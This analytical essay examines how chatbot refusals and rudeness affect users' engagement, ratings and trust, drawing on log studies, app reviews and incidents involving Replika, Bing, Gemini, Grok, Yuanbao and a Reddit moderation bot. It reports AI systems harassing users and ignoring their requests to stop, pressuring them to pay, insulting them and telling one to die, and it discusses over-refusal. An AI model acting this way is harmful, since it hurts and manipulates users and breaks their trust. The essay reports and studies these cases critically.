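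That is a heavy penalty, but side-by-side voting favours answers over refusals. A voter who sees a refusal beside a full reply will nearly always prefer the reply, just as people preferred a civil thread when Lu and colleagues put it next to an uncivil one. An ordinary user of an assistant sees only the refusal. Pasch also did not adjust for models refusing some kinds of request much more than others.

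Kireyev's own study gets closer to the effect of a refusal on someone using a single chatbot. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a risky request from one user and refuse a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev matched such conversations in two large public collections of chat logs and checked whether the user wrote anything after the model's first reply. The quantity of interest is

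τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T = 1 means that the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would write again after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for a reply that wasn't a refusal. So τ is the average effect of refusing on whether users write again, among the users the model refused.

Estimates from the logs were precise for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that people continued by between 2.9 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 17.4 (the original GPT-4 of March 2023). The other six showed no clear effect. The estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo was positive, at 8.2 points, but its interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to users who kept retrying the request.

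One weakness of the measure is that it counts someone who rephrases a rejected question four times as more engaged than someone who got a good answer and left satisfied. The method also assumes that nothing besides the matched features of the prompts affects both the refusal and the user's next move. Even so, it is more informative about behaviour than the Arena votes, and Kireyev suggests using it to study other features of a reply that vary by chance. Rudeness could in principle be one of them, so a company with enough logs could compare users whom its model had insulted with users who had typed nearly the same thing and received a civil answer. It would need many insults, though, because Kireyev required at least 500 refusals for a precise estimate.

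Refusals also provoke some abuse. In Searchable's data, 8% of abusive messages followed a refusal or a lecture, while 52% followed errors and misunderstandings. A refusal may still be as annoying as an error, or more so, because these shares depend on how often each occurs. If chatbots had refused in 2% of replies and made errors in 26%, for example, each refusal would have produced twice as much abuse as each error.

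*Let Them Down Easy!* compared reactions to different kinds of refusal with reactions to a full answer. Direct refusals produced the most negative reactions, and partial compliance produced the least negative ones. If a user asks for a vicious roast, for example, an assistant could partially comply by writing a gentle one, which would probably annoy the user less than a paragraph about respectful communication. Some refusals are very curt. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek often rejected developers' requests with an error code and the words "Content Exists Risk", and labelled the requests invalid although their format was correct.

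### Rude by design

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, argue that developers have come to equate good AI with sycophantic AI, which flatters and defers to its user. They explore systems that are disagreeable, rude or confrontational, or that interrupt the user, and suggest that these could sometimes help people question their assumptions, build resilience or develop healthier boundaries in relationships. They propose judging such systems by consent, context and framing.

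Their evidence consists of design ideas, some from a workshop where participants invented fictional products, so it can't show that antagonism works. Other work offers a little experimental support, such as a study in which an impolite robot coach made people exercise harder. The roast trend also shows that many people enjoy insults they have asked for.

The case for rude replies is weakest when the benefit comes from disagreement. An assistant can tell someone that their business plan will fail without calling them an idiot, and an insult may give them an excuse to ignore the criticism. The case is stronger when users want to build resilience. For example, a new call-centre worker who wants to practise handling abusive customers needs the chatbot to be rude.

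An "edgy" personality can also make an assistant less reliable, and users who ask for bluntness presumably still want true answers. Kate FitzGerald, of the QUT Digital Media Research Centre, describes a study of how chatbots handled conspiracy theories, in which the Fun Mode of Elon Musk's Grok performed worst on every dimension. It rarely treated the subject seriously, called conspiracy theories "a more entertaining answer", and offered to make pictures of them. The study compared different products, so the joking persona may not have caused all of this.

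Getting a user's consent to rudeness is harder than it seems. Someone who asks for a roast has agreed to be teased, but perhaps not about a divorce they mentioned in an earlier conversation. A person in a low mood may also ask for cruelty and get it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge many ethical difficulties of this sort. An assistant could ask which subjects are off limits before it starts, though this would make the joke somewhat less funny, and it could stop being rude as soon as the user stops playing along.

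## Reviews, surveys and usage data from deployed assistants

In nearly all the chatbot experiments, a researcher chose the assistant and participants had to keep using it until the end. People who review chatbots in an app store chose the product themselves and could delete it at any time, so their reviews should be better evidence of whether users leave after an insult.

### Reviews of chatbot apps

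Svikhnushina, Placinta and Pu (2021), in *User Expectations of Conversational Chatbots Based on Online Reviews*, analysed Google Play reviews of chatbots designed to talk about anything. They concluded that users feel apprehensive or angry towards rude or threatening chatbots and "cease using them quickly" (reprinted in Shin, Wang and Hsieh, 2024, *From Paper to Card*). Users reacted similarly to chatbots that asked for personal details too soon.

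*Discovering User Motivations and Experience of Open-Domain Chatbots Through App Reviews* (Placinta, 2022) describes a project on the same subject in more detail. Placinta chose 17 apps rated from 2.1 to 4.8 stars and collected 275,954 reviews. Removing very short reviews and those that a program scored as emotionally neutral left 75,790. Two people then labelled 480 of these, drawn equally from apps rated poor, fair, good and excellent. They labelled a review "rude" if the chatbot had insulted the reviewer, and used separate labels for threats, racism, intrusive questions, repetition and other faults.

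Placinta used the labels to predict each review's star rating. Insults and threats were associated with lower ratings, worse feelings about the chatbot and less willingness to recommend it. Politeness ranked first among the qualities that raised ratings, but rudeness ranked only fifth among the faults that lowered them, after intrusive questions, repetition, wandering off topic and inappropriate requests.

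It would be wrong to conclude that users mind repetition more than insults. Placinta standardised the labels, so each coefficient depends on how common a fault is as well as on how much it annoys people. If a fault appears in a share q of reviews and costs b stars when it does, the size of its coefficient is

b × √(q(1 − q))

In a hypothetical set of reviews, 2% mention insults, which lower the rating by 2.5 stars, and 20% mention repetition, which lowers it by one star. Multiplying each effect by the standard deviation of its predictor gives coefficients of 0.35 for insults and 0.40 for repetition. Repetition then looks slightly worse, although an insult lowers the rating two and a half times as much.

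Placinta also used a lenient threshold, keeping any label with a p-value of up to .15, so about four of the 27 labels would have been kept by chance even if none affected ratings. Rudeness and threats were kept in the analyses of star ratings, feelings and recommendations, which makes a fluke less likely, but all three analyses used the same 480 reviews. Racism was not among the labels kept in any of them, perhaps because too few reviewers mentioned it.

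Reviews are a poor way to estimate what share of insulted users leave. Suppose a chatbot insults 1,000 people and 100 of them stop using it. If 20% of those who leave write a review about the insult, but only 1% of those who stay do, there will be 20 reviews from people who left and nine from people who stayed. More than two thirds of the reviews would come from people who left, although only 10% of insulted users did. The finding that users leave quickly is therefore good evidence that some do, but not that most do.

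Svikhnushina and colleagues also noticed that some people wanted a cheekier chatbot once they knew it well. They write, in a passage reprinted by Shin and colleagues, that rudeness would probably put users off at first, but that some might prefer more of it after forming a social connection. Their example is a reviewer who found the chatbot "a little bit canned" after months of use.

This evidence is thin. Only 18 reviews dealt with politeness and social norms, and even fewer must have asked for cheekiness. Using a chatbot for months may make people enjoy its teasing, as familiarity does between friends, or the people who dislike teasing may have quit before then. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same users at the start and again several months later.

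### Companion apps

In Placinta's sample, people who called their chatbot by name gave it about 4.1 stars on average, compared with about 3 for people who used a pronoun or called it an object. Makers of companion apps encourage this kind of attachment. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may forgive more, but may also find a hostile reply more hurtful.

Replika, which has more than 10 million users, is the companion app with the best-documented complaints. Most of the research on it concerns sexual advances, not insults. Drexel University researchers analysed more than 35,000 Google Play reviews and found hundreds describing unwanted flirting, explicit photos or attempts to manipulate users into paying for upgrades, according to the university's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* The chatbot continued even after users had repeatedly asked it to stop. Even when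 an advance contains no rude words, ignoring a refusal gives users much the same reason to distrust the product as an insult does.

TimesLIVE's *When your AI friend turns predator* (2025) reports that 22% of users complained about a disregard for their boundaries, which makes the problem sound far more common than the study showed. The study, *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), gives 21 reviews as 2.6% of its total, so the total is about 800. These must be the reviews that described harassment, not all 35,000 reviews. The table converts the percentages on the assumption that they share this base.

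| Complaint | Share of harassment reviews | Approximate number | Share of all 35,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored boundaries | 22% | 180 | 0.5% |
| Unwanted photo requests | 13% | 105 | 0.3% |
| Pressure to upgrade | 11% | 90 | 0.3% |
| Criticism of the company | 2.6% | 21 | 0.06% |

Most people never review an app, so the share of users who had the experience could be higher or lower than these figures.

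The last row concerns who gets the blame. Many reviewers described the AI as "weird", and were surprised and disappointed that an app advertised as caring had turned to sex. Very few explicitly criticised Luka, the company behind it, though one who did wrote, "You used sex to sell your app and then denied it." But a one-star review hurts Luka whether or not it mentions the company, and reviewers who felt manipulated into paying were presumably blaming the company rather than the software.

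Long-term users seem more likely than new users to blame the company. *Technically Love* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about romantic relationships with AI. When a chatbot's replies became shorter or shallower, people often blamed an update or a stricter filter. Some also described chatbots that expressed anxiety or guilt, or shamed the user. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year knows how it normally behaves, so a sudden change looks like something the company did. A new user can't make that comparison and may assume the chatbot always behaves that way.

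Few of these people thought unexplained updates were reason enough to quit. That may reflect loyalty, but people who had quit were also less likely to post.

### Polite but condescending

Companies that try to remove every rude word from their assistants' replies can still annoy users. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people in seven large Reddit communities to stop posting toxic comments. The researchers invited users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour if their comments had been removed and had scored highly on Perspective, a toxicity classifier. Of the 893 people who agreed, some went into a control group with no chatbot. The researchers recorded 553 conversations.

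The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and never responded angrily, even to people who cursed at them. Many users thanked them for their advice, but others found them condescending, especially in the first version, which asked people why they had written the offending comment. One user asked whether the bot's actual purpose was "to piss me off". A typical reply explained that name-calling was not productive or respectful, which may sound like a lecture to someone who has just lost an argument.

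The researchers then made the chatbot more casual and had it ask about online behaviour in general.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Invited users who agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility from the user | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The change in manner probably helped, but the table can't show how much. The two versions ran at different times with different people, and the gentler invitation was accepted less than half as often as the blunter one. Suppose the 9% of recipients who accepted the gentler invitation would have accepted either one, and would have been hostile 11% of the time with either chatbot. If another 11% of recipients would have accepted only the blunter invitation, and were hostile about 45% of the time, that would explain the whole difference. This is plausible, because users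 with a more toxic history did have more hostile conversations.

Over the following month, the chatbot groups and the control groups didn't differ significantly in how toxic their comments were or how much they posted, either in the community that had invited them or across Reddit. Sending people an irritating chatbot therefore didn't noticeably drive them away from the host. But half the conversations had no more than three messages from each side, and people could ignore the chatbot and keep using Reddit, whereas the coder whom Yuanbao insulted could avoid it only by giving up the product. The researchers also didn't ask anyone about trust.

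### Public incidents

Far more people hear about a famous chatbot's bad reply than take part in any experiment, but there is very little data on how they react. The table covers six of the best-known cases.

| Incident | Who received the replies | What the company did | Figures on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Twitter users, in public | Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours | None, because the product had gone |
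| Bing chat, February 2023 | Early testers and journalists | Microsoft limited the length of chats | Bing passed 100 million daily users in March |
| DPD's service bot, January 2024 | One customer | DPD disabled the AI part | None known |
| Gemini, November 2024 | A student in Michigan | Google said it had acted to prevent similar replies | None known for the incident |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users of X, in public | X said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it | App revenue and downloads rose |
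| Yuanbao, January and February 2026 | Two users, in private | Tencent apologised each time | None known for the incidents |

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) compares Tay with Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which stayed popular. The paper suggests that the way a company describes a chatbot affects how people treat it. People had been led to expect about as much competence from Replika and the therapy chatbot Woebot as from Tay, but far more warmth, and they received them very differently. However, the comparison was made afterwards and covers only a few products, and Tay differed from them in other ways too, such as talking in public, which gave trolls an audience.

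Bing is the only case besides Grok with a usage figure. When a user correctly said that it was 2023, Bing's new chat feature told them to admit they were wrong and apologise. It also urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions, then loosened the limit within days. The 100 million daily users it announced in March included everyone who searched with Bing, whether or not they used the chat. The launch of the chat feature had also made Bing front-page news for the first time in years. The figure shows that the hostile replies didn't stop Bing from growing, but not how many more people might have used it without them.

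When the parcel company DPD's chatbot couldn't help a customer find a missing parcel, he amused himself by getting it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. Because he had asked for the swearing, it is weak evidence about the chatbot's good will. The failure to find the parcel probably hurt DPD's reputation more, since people who saw the screenshots might also need help finding a parcel.

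Gemini's message was much harder to excuse. The student was asking for help with homework about older people when the chatbot called him a burden on society and told him to die. Google described the reply as nonsensical. This explanation is similar to Tencent's and has the same weakness. The message was grammatical and clearly addressed to the reader, so users may find it hard to see it as random noise.

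Yuanbao's first insult became public when the user posted the conversation on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. According to EyeShenzhen (2026), Tencent apologized under the post and said that the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the reply.

OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes that Tencent also began work to prevent a recurrence. About six weeks later Yuanbao produced the obscene New Year greeting, which TechNode reports Tencent attributed to abnormal output during a multi-turn conversation. Anyone who had accepted the first apology now had reason to doubt both Yuanbao's politeness and Tencent's ability to fix the fault. The database entry for the second insult, OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), describes it as a violation of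 the user's personality rights. The database records harm to individuals but does not show whether other users changed their minds about Yuanbao.

### Grok's revenue after the antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X. In *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content*, Guarino (2025) reports that it gave antisemitic replies in July 2025, a few weeks after Musk had said he wanted it "retrained" because it was too politically correct. The worst appeared on 8 July. The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, and on 14 July it added animated companions for subscribers.

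ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with “Waifu” Companion* (2025) gives estimates from the data firm Appfigures for Grok's iPhone and iPad app. The download figure for 14 July is derived from the reported 40% rise the following day.

| July 2025 | Revenue that day | Downloads that day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, before Grok 4 | $99,000 | 52,000 |
| 11 July | $419,000 | 197,000 |
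| 14 July, companions released | $310,000 | About 122,000 |
| 15 July | $337,000 | 171,000 |

MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* presents the rise as having happened despite the antisemitic posts. It would be easy to go further and conclude that the posts did xAI no harm, or even that they were good publicity. The figures don't support either conclusion. The effect of the posts is

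actual revenue − revenue without the posts

and nobody knows the second number. If Grok 4 would otherwise have brought in $400,000 on 14 July, the posts cost xAI $90,000 that day. If it would have brought in $250,000, they earned xAI $60,000. The actual revenue is $310,000 in both cases.

Comparing Grok's revenue with ChatGPT's over the same week would account for anything that affected all chatbots, such as a holiday, but not for the launch of Grok 4. A better comparison would be between countries where the press covered the posts heavily and countries where it hardly mentioned them, since people in both could buy the new model. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) reports that revenue rose in every country where Grok had been earning money in June. If it rose less where coverage was heavier, that would be some evidence that the posts hurt revenue, although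 those countries might differ in other ways.

Daily revenue is also slow to reflect cancellations. A monthly subscriber who cancelled in disgust on 9 July had already paid, so xAI would lose nothing until the next payment was due, possibly weeks later. The figures for 11 July mostly show new customers arriving.

August is therefore more informative. Appfigures estimates that Grok's revenue after app store fees rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. If the stores took 30%, customers were spending about $313,000 a day in August, close to the 14 July level. So cancellations did not outweigh new sales. But Appfigures credits the growth to new features and Musk's promotion of them, which could have masked a smaller rise in cancellations.

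Large contracts are also hard to interpret. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its rivals. Officials had presumably been negotiating for months, so we can infer little from the timing about how they viewed the posts.

Yuanbao's New Year insult would be even harder to study, because any rise or fall in its use around then could have come from the prizes Chinese technology companies were giving away that week to attract chatbot users. The Information reports that ByteDance offered robots and cars, Alibaba gave out shopping vouchers, and Tencent promoted Yuanbao with 1 billion yuan (about $145 million) in red envelopes, the traditional gifts of cash.

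Star ratings combine reactions to a chatbot's replies with reactions to the rest of the product. In April 2023, Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, and users responded with one-star reviews. The Washington Times (2023) reports that the main complaint seemed to be that the chatbot had appeared without their consent. Others disliked its apparent access to their location or the lack of parental controls, and some feared that it could give inappropriate replies. A researcher who looked only at the average rating could easily have mistaken complaints about consent for complaints about the chatbot's replies. Usage data are also hard to interpret, because people who disliked My AI may have kept using Snapchat to talk to their friends.

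### Being insulted and hearing about it

Usage figures and surveys usually combine people who experienced a public incident in very different ways. Some received the toxic reply themselves. Others belong to a group that the chatbot attacked, such as Jewish users of X in Grok's case. Most have only seen a screenshot or a headline.

For a large product, the average will depend almost entirely on the people who only heard about it. Suppose a share e of users received an insult and their trust changed by x, while a share h heard about one and their trust changed by y. The average change is then

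e·x + h·y

Suppose an assistant insulted one user in 10,000, who lost two points of trust on a seven-point scale, while 30% of users heard about it and lost a tenth of a point each. The insulted users would lower average trust by 0.0002 points, and those who heard about it would lower it by 0.03 points, 150 times as much.

An ordinary survey can't reach enough insulted users to study them separately. If an assistant has insulted one user in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 users has about an 82% chance of including none of them. A survey could still measure how people react to news of the insults if it named the assistant and asked separately about personal experience and news coverage. The Talker Research and Tidio surveys asked instead about people's own rudeness to chatbots.

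A survey that asks people only once can't easily show cause and effect, even if it is well worded. Suppose people who remember the Grok posts trust Grok less than those who don't. The posts may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted Musk may have paid more attention to the story. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have asked the same people about Grok before July 2025. A polling company that regularly asked a panel about several named assistants would already have those earlier answers when the next incident happened.

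Finding the people who were insulted requires the company's help. Tencent found the January conversation in its logs, so it could presumably search for similar replies that nobody posted online. It could then check whether the users who received them returned to Yuanbao, and whether they still gave it code to debug.
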